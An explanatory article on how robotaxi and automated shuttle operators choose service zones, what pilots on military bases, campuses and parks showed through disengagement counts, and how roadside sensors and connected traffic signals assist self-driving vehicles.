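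Vogt's prediction about suburban software looks too strong, because Waymo started in the suburbs and has since succeeded on harder streets. It now reports 0.88 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 7.91 for human drivers. Waymo may have had to rewrite much of its software along the way, but the crash rates don't measure that.

### General first: Tesla and Wayve

Tesla planned to start its service in the parts of Austin, Texas, that it considered safest, and to have its cars avoid junctions they might not handle. Chief executive Elon Musk described this boundary as a precaution. Tesla had earlier wanted to avoid choosing a city or zone at all. According to InsideEVs, Musk promised a "generalized" system that could drive in any environment without boundaries, whereas Waymo relies on detailed maps of each city. When Tesla announced the geofenced launch, Electrek recalled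 Musk's earlier remark that "if you need a geofence area, you don't have real self-driving".

The London company Wayve has similarly argued that a system which has learned to drive in general should need little extra work in each new city. It trains a neural network to drive from sensor data without a high-definition map. This approach also suits its business, because Wayve licenses its technology to carmakers, as Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) mentions, and car buyers want to drive beyond one mapped zone.

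If this is right, the first city hardly matters for engineering, and a company can choose it for law and convenience. Austin suited Tesla because Texas has few restrictions and the company has its headquarters there. But Electrek reported that Tesla was using software optimised for its Austin zone, which is what an easy-first company would do. A boundary drawn out of caution looks the same on a map as one the software needs, but the company should later be able to move the cautious one more quickly and cheaply.

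Tesla's record so far is mixed. It began rides without a safety operator seven months after its launch, and only in "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). In August 2026, 14 months after the launch, Bonk (2026) could say only that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without safety operators, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

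Tesla has expanded to new cities faster than Waymo did in its first years. On November 2, 2026, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offered rides without safety operators, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. San Antonio followed a week later, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026). All eight cities are in Texas or Florida, which have permissive laws and very little snow. They give some evidence that the system carries over between warm, flat cities with wide roads, but none that it would work in a snowy winter like Boston's.

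### Drawing the zone inside the city

After picking a city, a company decides which streets, hours and speeds to allow. Tesla's first zone in Austin, in June 2025, covered several square miles, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Launches Long-Promised Robotaxi Service for Select Riders* (2025). It lay just across the river south of downtown and seems to have included the busy shopping streets of South Congress Avenue and South Lamar Boulevard, as GDN Online reported from screenshots. Tesla left out downtown, the most crowded district, but kept some streets where people want rides.

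Tesla then restricted the service within that boundary. Under the rules that Carscoops published, rides were available from 6 am to midnight but not at airports, and bad weather might stop the service. AutoGuide's *Tesla Robotaxis Are Officially On The Loose In Texas* reports that the cars also avoided highways and complex major junctions. Only invited customers could ride, and a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat with a button that could stop the car.

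On a regular grid, a car that would have gone straight through an excluded junction has to turn off one block early, go around it and rejoin the road on the far side. This adds two blocks and four turns, including two left turns. If those left turns cross heavy traffic, the detour could be harder than the junction. The software therefore has to compare whole routes, and some destinations may become too awkward to serve.

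By December 2, 2026, Tesla had extended its Austin area to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Tesla's fleet across all cities had passed 1,300 vehicles by one crowd-sourced count, including the Cybercab, a two-seater with no pedals or steering wheel. Tesla hadn't said whether the 10 million miles included driving with safety operators, so they are hard to use as evidence for the driverless zone.

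Zoox widened its zone in Las Vegas in smaller steps, and it relaxed several limits at once.

| Date | Area | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One-mile loop near the depot | Up to 35 mph; employees only |
| March 2024 | Within five miles of its Las Vegas headquarters | Up to 45 mph; night and light rain added; employees only |
| September 2025 | Five pick-up points in the resort district | Open to the public, free of charge |
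| November 2026 | Most big Strip hotels, the convention centre, the airport, downtown and the Arts District | 6 am to 3 am; paid; designated pick-up areas |

EVMagz describes the 2023 loop, and The Star's *Amazon's Zoox robotaxis to drive faster, farther, at night in Las Vegas* (2024) describes the changes made in March 2024. A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 79 square miles, but the new kinds of road probably mattered more than the area. The Robot Report lists three-lane roads, harder lane changes, double turn lanes and unprotected right turns onto fast roads. In ODD terms, the company added entries under scenery, weather and speed while it moved the geofence.

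When Zoox opened to the public, rides could begin and end at only five points, including the Luxor hotel and Topgolf, a driving range and bar. Five points allow only 20 trips, counting each direction separately (5 × 4), so engineers could rehearse every one many times. Fifty points would allow 2,450. With fixed points, the car also doesn't have to find a safe place to stop on a busy street, and hotels already have ride-hailing areas. Motional, a rival owned mostly by Hyundai, also began with designated locations when it launched on the Las Vegas Strip with Uber, according to Motional (2026).

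Zoox left the airport until later, although it was an obvious source of passengers. The company began testing there in spring 2025 with ordinary cars fitted with its sensors, and its robotaxis began carrying airport passengers in September 2026, according to Electronics360's *Zoox robotaxi deployment begins in Las Vegas* (2026). By then the company could charge fares. Focal News' *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026) describes the November expansion, after which the service still closed for three hours a night.

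### When the government picks the zone

In China, provincial and city governments select and publish the roads and areas where companies may test, under trial rules that three national ministries issued in 2021. A company first tests on closed ground, then applies to use the listed roads. It must test on them without causing a crash before it can carry passengers there.

Beijing set up its demonstration zone in 2020 around Yizhuang, a planned industrial and technology district in the south-east of the city. The early phases covered about 60 square kilometres (23 square miles), and the city fitted many of the junctions with roadside equipment. Regulators gave permissions in stages, first letting companies move the safety operator from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, and later letting them take the operator out of the car. A 2022 regulation lets Shenzhen open a whole district to testing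 if the district's roadside equipment is fairly complete.

In an American state such as Texas, the state decides whether the cars may drive at all, and the company draws the boundary. In a Chinese city, the company chooses among areas that officials have already drawn. Officials have their own aims, since a pilot zone can attract robotaxi companies and their suppliers to a new district and keeps early vehicles out of the crowded old centre. This makes it harder to judge a company by the number of cities it serves, because a service in five Chinese cities may be running in five new districts that officials picked for much the same reasons.

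### Scoring two imaginary zones

Suppose a company is choosing between a suburb in a dry state and the centre of a coastal city. It scores each zone out of 10 on five criteria, with a higher score being better for the company. It then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

| Criterion | Weight | Suburb | City centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of driving | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Paying demand | 2 | 3 | 9 |
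| Weather | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Law and public reception | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Depot and engineers nearby | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| **Weighted total** | | **61** | **51** |

The suburb scores 10 points more than the city centre. If the company raises the weight on demand from 2 to 4 and changes nothing else, the suburb scores 67 and the city centre 69. The city centre comes out ahead once the weight passes about 3.7. A company that is running short of money, or whose investors want to see fares, could easily raise the weight that far.

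Lowering the weight on ease can also reverse the result. With demand back at 2, the zones tie when ease has a weight of 1, and the city centre wins when the weight is lower. Vogt in effect gave ease a very low weight, because he thought success on easy streets would count for little later. The weight should also fall as a system improves. Waymo chose the Phoenix suburbs in 2016, but by 2022 it was also carrying riders in downtown Phoenix and San Francisco.

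If a state forbids driverless operation, no amount of demand makes up for it. A sensible company would therefore rule out such places first and add up scores only for the rest.

Some zones partly avoid the trade-off. The Las Vegas Strip is crowded, but it has dry weather, a simple layout, permissive laws and hotels full of people without cars. If it scored 5 for ease, 9 for demand, 9 for weather, 8 for law and reception and 6 for depots, its total would be 64 with the original weights and 82 with the higher weight on demand, above both imaginary zones in each case. The scores are guesses, but they may help explain why Aptiv, Zoox and Motional all chose a city that Toews considered a fairly small market.

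## What have pilots on military bases, campuses and private sites shown?

Pilots on bases, campuses and parks have shown that a small automated shuttle can carry passengers along a simple route at 5 to 10 mph, as long as someone on board can take over. They have not shown that the shuttle can run without that person. The safety operator had to step in every few miles in the pilots where evaluators counted interventions.

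One of the best-known early tests was the Urban Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in November 2007 at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California. Eleven driverless cars set out to cover about 60 miles in under six hours, obeying California's traffic rules among cars with human drivers. Six finished, and a team from Carnegie Mellon University won. The course was much simpler than real streets because it had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and DARPA gave the teams a digital map of the roads in advance. Even so, the cars from MIT and Cornell ran into each other at low speed. Later pilots took place on sites that were still in use, so they also had to deal with pedestrians.

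### What a single owner can offer

On an American army base, one officer can approve a pilot that in a city may need agreement from a state regulator, a transport department, the police and the utilities that dig up the road. At Fort Bragg in North Carolina, a shuttle pilot needed consent from the base's transport, hospital and legal offices, and then from the installation commander. Ordinary federal transport rules and local codes did not apply, and the commander could alter the roads.

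In *ARIBO drives acceptance of automated vehicles at SmartAmerica Challenge* (Aliotta, 2014), Corey Clothier, a consultant on the Army's programme, called such places "semi-controlled" and said they let the team test the technology and its safety while building a business case. The term fairly describes Fort Bragg. About 50,000 service members work there and nearly 30,000 people live there, so the commander can set rules for traffic but can't keep it away.

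An owner can also change the site when a vehicle has trouble with it. For a 2021 pilot in Yellowstone National Park, the park service and the company that runs its lodges added seven stop signs, filled potholes and laid gravel where the shuttles cut a corner. They also moved a rubbish container that made the shuttles brake whenever they passed it. A city could do this too, but it would probably take longer and face more objections.

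A site's owner often knows who will ride, when, and where they will go. At Fort Bragg, the riders were patients going from one barracks to one hospital. But Straub points out in *The Impact of Autonomy-Enabled Vehicles and System Controls on Non-Users* that other people on the site have to deal with the vehicles whether they want to or not, and proposes studying how rules of the road and infrastructure changes could help them.

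Outside rules can still apply to a pilot on private or federal land. NHTSA required a trained operator on board in the national parks, and it approved the exact path of a campus shuttle in Charlotte, North Carolina.

### Fort Bragg: a shuttle for injured soldiers

The Army's vehicle research centre conceived the programme, Applied Robotics for Installations and Base Operations (ARIBO), in 2011. Fort Bragg needed it because many injured soldiers in its Warrior Transition Battalion could not walk to the Womack Army Medical Center, although they lived close by. The existing shuttle was slow, so some missed appointments. The base had enough vehicles but not enough drivers, according to RFID Journal's *ARIBO*. The new service would also let soldiers book rides and would remind them of appointments, as Mottern, Putney and colleagues (2016) describe in *Moving Technology Forward by Putting Robots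 to Work on Military Installations*.

ARIBO's first pilot, with two shuttles at Stanford University, began in April 2014. The Fort Bragg service started later than the Army had planned. Route Fifty's *Army tests driverless vehicles in 'living lab'* (2014) gave September 2014 as its start date, but it began in May 2016.

The team converted small electric Cushman vehicles, which Price, in *Army Shuttles Driving Themselves At Fort Bragg*, called "essentially" large golf carts. The shuttles served five stops in an area of about one square mile, on weekdays from 8 am to 3:30 pm. Their top speed was 25 mph, but they averaged 8 to 10 mph. The contractor, Robotic Research, designed the system to work out its position without GPS by recognising buildings and other permanent structures.

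The zone was small but not especially easy. It included car parks, pavements, a junction with traffic lights, and traffic circles outside the hospital. The shuttles also had to cross a four-lane divided road with several blind spots. The team put fixed lidar sensors (laser scanners) there to detect what the shuttles' own sensors could not, but it made no other major change to the roads.

The team introduced automation in two phases. In the first, people drove the shuttles while the sensors and software recorded each trip. Researchers set upper and lower limits for acceptable performance, then compared the software with the human drivers. This let them test the system in real traffic without adding risk for passengers. In the second phase, from January 2017, the software drove and a safety operator watched. The team found that the automated shuttles were about as reliable as the human-driven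 ones and followed the rules of the road about as well, and it recorded no incidents.

When Price rode the shuttle that year, it stopped at one junction for a car that had right of way but didn't move. The shuttle had to stop twice before the other driver turned. Human drivers often have the same trouble at junctions.

### What 127 riders can show

The first phase had 112 riders and the second only 15. If each of those 15 took one ride without trouble, that would be very weak evidence of reliability. A system that failed on 18% of its rides would still have a 5% chance of completing 15 in a row, since 0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05.

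Government Technology's *Driverless Shuttles at Fort Bragg Boast Autonomous Future* puts the shuttles' total at close to 1,000 trips, many more than these figures suggest, but that probably includes trips with no passengers and some with a human driver. Even if the software had driven every trip, 1,000 half-mile trips would total 500 miles. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 1.6 million miles without a reported crash is 3,200 times that distance.

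The riders' opinions also come from a small group. In a survey, 81% were positive about the vehicle's trustworthiness, 77% about its safety and 69% about its usefulness. All of the survey's published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 26 people.

The pilot was more useful as practice. It gave the team a way to introduce automation in stages and helped create an insurance product for automated vehicles. Riders wanted more legroom, which matters to someone with an injured leg. The team also concluded that the shuttle should signal to pedestrians when it was waiting for them, perhaps by sounding its horn.

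The pilot did not solve the shortage of drivers, because every automated shuttle still had a safety operator. Edward Mottern, Robotic Research's project manager, told Price that one robot-driven vehicle could replace up to eight conventional ones and save Fort Bragg millions of dollars a year. That would require far more passengers than the pilot had, and shuttles without operators.

### Fort Carson: a year planned, about six months delivered

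Fort Carson, an army base in Colorado, also had a practical reason to try automated shuttles. Its ordinary shuttles stopped at 6 pm, and many new soldiers had no car. Two automated shuttles were to run in the evenings between the barracks, the shops and a gym for a year from September 2020 (Prater, 2020, *Carson becomes a test bed for latest AV*). Cameras along the road would record how drivers and pedestrians behaved around the shuttles. The organisers hoped to produce a plan for using automated vehicles on bases across the country (METRO Magazine, 2020, *First Transit, Perrone Robotics to Operate AVs in Colo. Smart Transportation Testbed*).

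Both articles said the shuttles supported Level 5 automation, which Prater explained as driving "under any condition". This was an exaggeration, because the shuttles followed a fixed route at no more than 25 mph with someone on board who could take over.

The Fort Carson shuttle ran until March 2021 on a 3.1-mile route and carried 204 people, according to Government Technology's *Autonomous Mobility Pilots Show Opportunities and Shortfalls*. It averaged fewer than two riders an evening over roughly 120 weekday evenings, though the pandemic must have kept some people away. The shuttle was part of a $4 million programme, but US Ignite's *Fort Carson Smart Transportation Testbed* shows that the money also paid for a wireless network and drones that look for debris on runways, so dividing the total by 204 would exaggerate the cost of each ride.

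US Ignite, the non-profit that helped run the project, changed the route several times to suit the soldiers. Its chief executive, Nick Maynard, said small changes to the route and timetable could have a big effect on ridership. He also said it was very hard to find good uses for a vehicle that can't go faster than 10 mph and runs only a few hours a day.

Useful stops also tend to be on busy roads, even on a base. The route reached the places soldiers wanted to visit, but it took the shuttles through "challenging intersections and heavily trafficked roadways", according to US Ignite's *Mountain Express Automated Shuttle*. A company choosing a city zone faces the same trade-off between easy driving and demand.

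### UNC Charlotte: trouble at the traffic lights

Evaluations of campus and park shuttles show more clearly what went wrong, because they include counts of disengagements. In the second half of 2023, the company Beep ran a Navya shuttle on 2.2 miles of road at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. The shuttle shared the road with cars, buses, bicycles, scooters and golf carts. The speed limit was 20 mph, but Beep capped the shuttle at 12 mph and it averaged about 6 mph.

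Golchin, Grandhi and colleagues (2024), in *UNC Charlotte Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Study*, sorted the disengagements by cause.

| Cause | Disengagements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions with traffic lights | 119 | 45% |
| Other road users, mostly vehicles in the way | 49 | 18% |
| Vegetation | 24 | 9% |
| Lost positioning or data signal | 21 | 8% |
| Blocked stop | 18 | 7% |
| Other obstacles | 13 | 5% |
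| Six other causes | 23 | 9% |

These add up to 267, although the study's text gives 244. The larger number also fits the study's counts for each stretch of road. The shuttle made 825 round trips, or about 1,800 miles if every trip covered the whole route, so a disengagement happened roughly every seven miles.

The route had only four sets of traffic lights, but they caused almost half of the problems. The shuttle relied on radio messages from the signals, and when the link failed it could stop at a green light, and the operator would then drive it through manually. This was mostly a communications problem, so a better link might have prevented many of the 119 traffic-light cases. The 49 cases with other road users look harder to fix, since the shuttle's software often couldn't steer around a vehicle in its path.

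Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha (2025) explain in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* that the shuttle made only right turns at junctions, to follow NHTSA's guidelines. This avoided left turns, which are among the hardest manoeuvres. Where the direct way to the Science Building was a left turn, the shuttle turned right into a car park, then right again onto the main road. A campus can let a shuttle use its car park this way, but a robotaxi in a city can't count on finding one.

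The university also cut back branches along the whole route in August, because leaves kept blocking the shuttle's path or interfering with its sensors. One stretch between student residences had 22 disengagements from environmental causes that month, and the number fell sharply afterwards. The shuttle's software had not improved at recognising leaves, so it would probably have had the same problem on another overgrown road.

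Grandhi and colleagues then used a model to estimate how much disengagements slowed the shuttle, accounting for factors such as crossings and the number of extra stops. The model predicts the logarithm of speed. A disengagement lowered this by 0.803, so the shuttle covered that stretch at about 45% of the speed it would otherwise have reached (e^(−0.803) ≈ 0.45). A single pedestrian crossing lowered it by 0.339, making the shuttle 29% slower than on a stretch with none. The researchers caution that a campus may not represent larger urban areas, and that the shuttle didn't run in heavy rain.

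### Reliable service is not the same as reliable driving

The Charlotte shuttle's average uptime, the share of scheduled hours in which it ran, rose from 76% in August to 96% in December. But the median share of the time it drove itself fell from about 95% in July to about 85% in December. The staff got better at keeping the service running, partly by driving the shuttle themselves.

The uptime figures are probably too favourable as well, because Golchin and colleagues excluded days when the service was suspended from morning to evening. They list 59 suspensions apart from holidays. Of these, 43 had technical causes, mainly low batteries and lost satellite positioning, and nine were due to bad weather.

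It is also unclear how many people used the shuttle. The study reports 565 riders on 825 trips, 64 of which were empty, but the other 761 trips would have carried at least one rider each, or at least 761 in total. Either way, the 15-person shuttle was nearly empty most of the time.

### Two national parks

The US National Park Service tested automated shuttles at two sites in 2021. The Wright Brothers National Memorial in North Carolina ran one EasyMile EZ10 on a 1.5-mile loop from April to July. Yellowstone ran two Olli shuttles from Local Motors on two routes of about the same length, one after the other, from June to August. Far more people rode these shuttles than those on the army bases. The shuttles carried 10,057 passengers at Yellowstone and 3,380 at the Wright Brothers memorial, according to the National Park Service's *NPS Emerging Mobility* (2022).

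In surveys, 83% of shuttle riders at Yellowstone and 62% at the Wright Brothers memorial said they rode for a fun experience, while only 2% and 7%, respectively, rode just to reach a destination. High ridership at a tourist site is therefore weak evidence that people would use such a shuttle every day.

The shuttle at the Wright Brothers memorial averaged 5.2 mph and ran for 279 of its 384 scheduled hours, as Cregger, Mahavier and colleagues (2022) report in *First in Flight, First in Automation*. Batteries caused eight of the service suspensions and weather caused seven. One visitor who had difficulty walking rode to the far end of the loop, but then it started to rain and the shuttle went back to its shed. An operator that stops service in bad weather needs another way to bring passengers back.

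The shuttle had 620 disengagements on 809 round trips, or about one every two miles. EasyMile recorded three kinds:

- **Emergency stops (82)** were hard stops, which either the operator or the shuttle's computer could trigger.
- **Soft stops (410)** were gentler. The records attribute all of them to the operator, though this may be a reporting error.
- **Circumventions (128)** were detours in which the operator drove around an obstacle by hand.

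If the records are right, many of the soft stops may reflect the operators more than the software. Evaluators who visited the site noticed that the operator sometimes took over when he or she expected a problem. The pilot also used many different operators, and some were probably more cautious than others. The number of disengagements can therefore rise or fall without any change in the vehicle.

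The car park was the worst part of the route, with 23% of the disengagements in less than 9% of the distance, or about three times the rate per mile elsewhere. Long vehicles stuck out of their parking spaces, and people walked and drove in all directions. On the rest of the loop, traffic was mostly one-way or separated. This is some of the clearest evidence from any of these sites that simple roads make driving easier, because the same vehicle and operators passed through both areas on every trip.

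Plants caused trouble here too. Weeds within 18 inches of the road made the shuttle slow or stop, so staff mowed as often as every three days. They told the evaluators they couldn't keep that up long term.

The software drove about 87% of the time, but a person still made some of the most important decisions during that driving. The shuttle stopped at every stop sign and pedestrian crossing, and the operator pressed a button when it was safe to go on. Other drivers tried to overtake the shuttle while it waited at an empty crossing, which put pedestrians at risk, although the park had told motorists not to pass it at all. After the first week, EasyMile changed the procedure at that crossing, and the park allowed drivers to overtake the shuttle while it was moving.

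The National Park Service concluded that such shuttles were "not ready to provide useful public transportation service in complex environments". It said future tests would try different vehicles or uses. That conclusion applies to the slow shuttles of 2021, not to the robotaxis of 2026, which use different sensors and software and have had far more funding.

### Voyage and the retirement communities

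The start-up Voyage, founded in 2017, built its whole strategy around private communities. It began at The Villages in San Jose, California, a retirement community with about 4,000 residents and 15 miles of road. It then announced a service in a Florida community of the same name, with about 125,000 residents and 750 miles of road.

The idea was sensible because traffic in these communities is slow and residents who have given up driving need a way to get around. Unlike visitors to a national park, residents are there all year and make the same kinds of trip repeatedly. Voyage could also hope to grow by adding similar communities instead of moving straight to city centres.

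But moving from San Jose to Florida multiplied the road network by 50 and added far more golf carts, which many people in the Florida community drive instead of cars. The two communities need different ODDs even though they have the same name and the same kind of resident.

Cruise bought Voyage in March 2021, before Voyage had opened a regular driverless service, so Voyage's strategy was never fully tested. The purchase shows that Voyage's team and technology had some value to a company working in San Francisco, but it doesn't show that software developed in a retirement community would have worked there.

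### A collision in the Paralympic village

In August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette shuttle hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired Japanese judo competitor, while he was walking in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympic Games. The village was closed to ordinary traffic, and the shuttle had operators on board and was moving at only 1 to 2 km/h. His injuries were minor, but he missed his event.

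According to Toyota, the shuttle had stopped at a junction and an operator had restarted it manually to make the turn. Its sensors detected Kitazono at the crossing and the automatic brake came on. The operator also applied the emergency brake, but the shuttle touched Kitazono before it stopped completely.

At 2 km/h, a vehicle with the half-second delay and firm braking used earlier stops in about 30 centimetres, so speed was hardly the problem. The operator had to judge whether a person near the crossing would wait. A sighted pedestrian might have noticed the shuttle and stepped back, but the organisers knew that some residents of this village would not be able to see it. An ODD entry that lists only "pedestrians" doesn't account for people who can't get out of the way.

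The collision was a failure of the whole arrangement of vehicle, operators and guides at the crossings, not just the software, since a person had restarted the shuttle. Toyota suspended the service for several days, then resumed it with more guides, more staff on board and louder warning sounds. Akio Toyoda, then the company's president, said the accident showed that automated vehicles were not yet realistic for ordinary roads.

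### Fairfax: a similar shuttle on public streets

A pilot in Fairfax County, Virginia, came closest to testing whether such a shuttle can move from a sheltered site to ordinary streets. From October 2020, the shuttle ran between a Metro station and a shopping district in Merrifield. Planners chose the route to meet a need for transport rather than to suit the vehicle. The route had two to four lanes, a 25 mph speed limit, two junctions with traffic lights and several with stop signs, and its traffic was heavier than on a typical EasyMile route.

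The shuttle was a third-generation EasyMile EZ10, the same model the Wright Brothers memorial used a few months later. EasyMile advertised it as capable of Level 4 driving in some ODDs. The evaluators expected to run it at Level 2, which requires constant human supervision, according to *Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area* (2022).

Researchers from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted the shuttle with five cameras and divided the route into 54 sections. EasyMile's reports gave the time of each stop or takeover. Trained reviewers then watched the video of each event, noted its likely cause and matched the event to a section of the route.

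In seven months, 852 events were counted: 148 emergency stops, 449 soft stops, 189 manual detours and 66 events involving the timing of traffic lights. In 41 cases, none of them a crash, the reviewers judged that someone in or near the shuttle was at risk. The emergency stops, some of which had no visible cause, were hard enough to slide a passenger without a seat belt off the seat.

Over the seven months, emergency stops became less common and soft stops more common. The operators had apparently learned where the shuttle was likely to brake hard, so they stopped it gently first. This made the ride more comfortable, but it also meant a person was compensating for the software more often.

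### The roads that caused most trouble

Four-way junctions with stop signs had the highest rates of soft stops, manual detours and safety-critical events. Drivers there have to work out whose turn it is, much as in the stand-off Price saw at Fort Bragg. The researchers blamed the shuttle's conservative software for many of the interventions.

Three-lane roads with a middle turning lane also caused problems. The shuttle averaged only 6 to 8 mph, so drivers overtook it, sometimes towards oncoming traffic, and then cut in so closely that it braked hard. Its low speed shortened its stopping distance but encouraged other people to take risks. This was much less of a problem on a park loop with one-way traffic.

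Other features caused trouble in different ways:

- **Right-turn lanes** had more emergency stops and safety-critical events than left-turn lanes. The researchers suspected that operators paid less attention during what seemed an easier turn.
- **Left-turn lanes** had more soft stops and manual detours.
- **Roads without clear markings** also had more of both, perhaps because operators trusted the software less there.
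- **Car park entrances** could be difficult, especially where several came together.

Junctions with traffic lights gave less trouble than the researchers expected, although at least once a week the shuttle was still in a junction when the light turned yellow or red. But at Charlotte, traffic lights were the leading cause of disengagements. The two shuttles came from different makers and the studies counted different things, so road features that were difficult in one pilot may not be difficult in another.

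In their 2022 report, the researchers concluded that the EZ10 was not yet operating at Level 4 on moderately complex routes. They recommended keeping such shuttles out of normal traffic as far as possible and using them for short links to public transport.

### Why Fairfax is not a controlled experiment

The Fairfax and Wright Brothers memorial pilots used the same model and counted the same three kinds of event. The table leaves out Fairfax's 66 traffic-light events, a kind the park did not count. Fairfax's schedule allowed four hours a day, four days a week, for about 30 weeks, or at most about 480 hours.

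| | Wright Brothers memorial | Fairfax |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stops | 82 (13%) | 148 (19%) |
| Soft stops | 410 (66%) | 449 (57%) |
| Manual detours | 128 (21%) | 189 (24%) |
| Total | 620 | 786 |
| Hours | 279 in operation | Up to 480 scheduled |
| Events per hour | 2.2 | At least 1.6 |

On these figures, the public streets don't look clearly worse than the park. If the Fairfax shuttle ran for 350 of its scheduled hours, the two rates would be almost the same. The type of road may still have mattered, because other conditions also differed. At the park, weeds set off the sensors and operators changed often. In Fairfax, the pandemic made traffic unusually light, and the shuttle ran only from 10 am to 2 pm, which avoided rush hour. Any of these could have changed the rates by more than the difference between the two sites.

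A proper test would alternate the same shuttle, with the same software and operators, between the street route and an easy control loop during the same weeks. Evaluators would record the hours and miles on each route and define every event the same way on both. A human-driven shuttle on the street route would also help, since some of the conflicts with other drivers might happen to any vehicle that keeps stopping.

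Fairfax had none of this, because its planners set out to provide a transport service. They had only one shuttle, so running it on a control loop would have interrupted passenger service. They would also have had to find, map and approve a second route. The researchers could compare sections of the route, but these differed in several ways at once. If a junction had stop signs, a turning lane and a car park entrance, the researchers could not tell how much each contributed.

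Moving a shuttle between sites doesn't solve the problem by itself. The Utah Department of Transportation and the state's transit authority ran a shuttle pilot at eight locations over 17 months, staying at each for a few days to eight weeks. With stays that short, the effects of a week of storms or a new operator could easily be mistaken for a difference between the roads.

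## Which problems can roadside sensors and connected signals remove?

Roadside equipment can help a self-driving vehicle read a traffic light, or detect a person or vehicle hidden behind something, when its own sensors can't. It can also extend the vehicle's sensing range. Roadside data usually makes detection considerably more accurate on recordings from real junctions. There is much less evidence that it makes driving safer, and the leading robotaxi services of 2026 do not appear to need it.

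### Traffic lights that broadcast their state

A car's cameras may fail to read a traffic light because of low sun or a tall lorry in front. At a big junction, the software also has to work out which of several lights applies to its lane. It usually can't tell from an image how many seconds of green remain.

At a connected signal, the controller that switches the lights also broadcasts by radio the state of each light and the expected time of its next change. The vehicle's software checks that the message is recent, uses a map of the junction to find the light for the vehicle's lane, and passes that light's state and timing to the planning software, which decides whether to stop.

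The countdown is most useful to slow vehicles. At 7 mph, a shuttle needs almost 10 seconds to clear 30 metres of junction, while a car at 30 mph needs just over two. If six seconds of green remain, the car can go but the shuttle should wait. The Fairfax shuttle was regularly still in the junction when the light changed.

Faster vehicles can use the countdown to avoid stopping. Caixin Global (2021) mentions this as one use of a system from Baidu, the Chinese technology company that runs robotaxis. A car 200 metres from a light that will turn green in 20 seconds can slow to 22 mph and arrive as it changes. The countdown may be wrong if the signal adjusts its timing to traffic.

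A vehicle that relies only on the radio link to read traffic lights can fail when the link drops. At Charlotte, this could stop the shuttle at a green light. A vehicle that also reads the lights with a camera can continue when one source fails, and can treat the light as red if the two disagree. Neither source warns of a driver running a red light, so detecting one requires a sensor pointed at the road.

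### Detecting people behind a van

When a van 10 metres ahead hides a person, even a car with perfect sensors must keep to about 17 mph to stop in time. A sensor across the street could detect the person earlier. The Fort Bragg team put fixed lidars at a four-lane crossing for much the same reason.

A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 25 metres to stop, a distance it covers in just under two seconds at that speed. A pedestrian walks about 2.6 metres in the same time. The roadside sensor removes the blind spot, but it has to detect the pedestrian while she is still 2.6 metres from the car's path, perhaps on the pavement. The car's software must then predict whether she will step into the road, because the car would hardly move if it braked for everyone near a kerb.

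Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CoInfra*, measured how much a vehicle's own lidar misses at a roundabout. They mounted 14 sensor units on light poles at the University of Waterloo in Canada, about 7.5 metres up, each with a lidar, two cameras, a small computer and a 5G modem. Eight of them cover the roundabout. The researchers drove an automated shuttle through it and counted the laser points that landed on each nearby road user. They treated a pedestrian or cyclist as observable if at least 10 points landed on them, and a vehicle if at least 30 did. The table gives the share of moments when every relevant road user was observable.

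| Shuttle's position | Road users to watch | Shuttle's lidar alone | With roadside lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the roundabout | Vehicles already in it | 97% | 100% |
| In the roundabout | People crossing | 76% | 99.6% |
| In the roundabout | Vehicles entering | 46% | 100% |
| In the roundabout | People waiting to cross | 33% | 86% |

The poles added little while the shuttle was approaching, when it had a clear view, and a great deal once it was inside. But a car with 25 laser points on it fails the test, though a good detector might still find it, especially with a camera. The shuttle runs were also all in clear weather.

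### Merging several views

No single pole covers the whole roundabout, so the Waterloo system combines data from all of them. The poles take readings at the same moment, ten times a second. Each pole's computer takes about 52 milliseconds to find and track objects, then sends a short list of those objects over a commercial 5G network. A server merges the lists into one description of the scene and sends it to the shuttle, whose software displays it alongside the shuttle's own detections.

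If the server waits for every message, the slowest pole delays the rest, so Ning and colleagues set a deadline at the slowest pole's average recent delay plus two standard deviations. If eight poles had independent delays with the same normal distribution, each message would arrive in time 97.7% of the time, but all eight would do so only 83% of the time (0.977⁸ ≈ 0.83). When the researchers replayed recorded network delays, all eight arrived in time in 97.9% of cases, probably because most poles were faster than the slowest one.

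When a pole's data arrives late, the system uses the last known position and speed of each object to estimate where it is now. In the replay, this let the server meet its deadline without losing any objects, and the wait for 99% of readings was at most 57 milliseconds, down from 76. The average wait was 42 milliseconds. Processing on the pole brings the total to about 94 milliseconds, before the server sends anything to the shuttle.

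### Raw data, features or finished objects

A roadside unit can send raw data, features or an object list. Raw data is the laser points or images themselves. Features are grids of numbers that a neural network computes from the raw data partway through detection. An object list contains only the final detections, such as a car of a certain size at a certain position.

If roadside sensors send raw data or features, the vehicle can combine weak evidence from them with its own. For example, if the roadside lidar puts six points on a cyclist and the car's lidar puts five, neither may be enough for a detection, but 11 together might be. Object lists are smaller, but they include only what each side has already detected, so the cyclist could be missing from both.

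Most of the measurements come from *DAIR-V2X*, a set of recordings from Beijing that Yu, Luo and colleagues (2022) released for research. They drove a car with a lidar and a camera through 28 junctions that had their own sensors, and selected 100 scenes of 20 seconds each. For their main test, they used 9,311 pairs of readings, one from the car and one from the junction, recorded within 30 milliseconds of each other.

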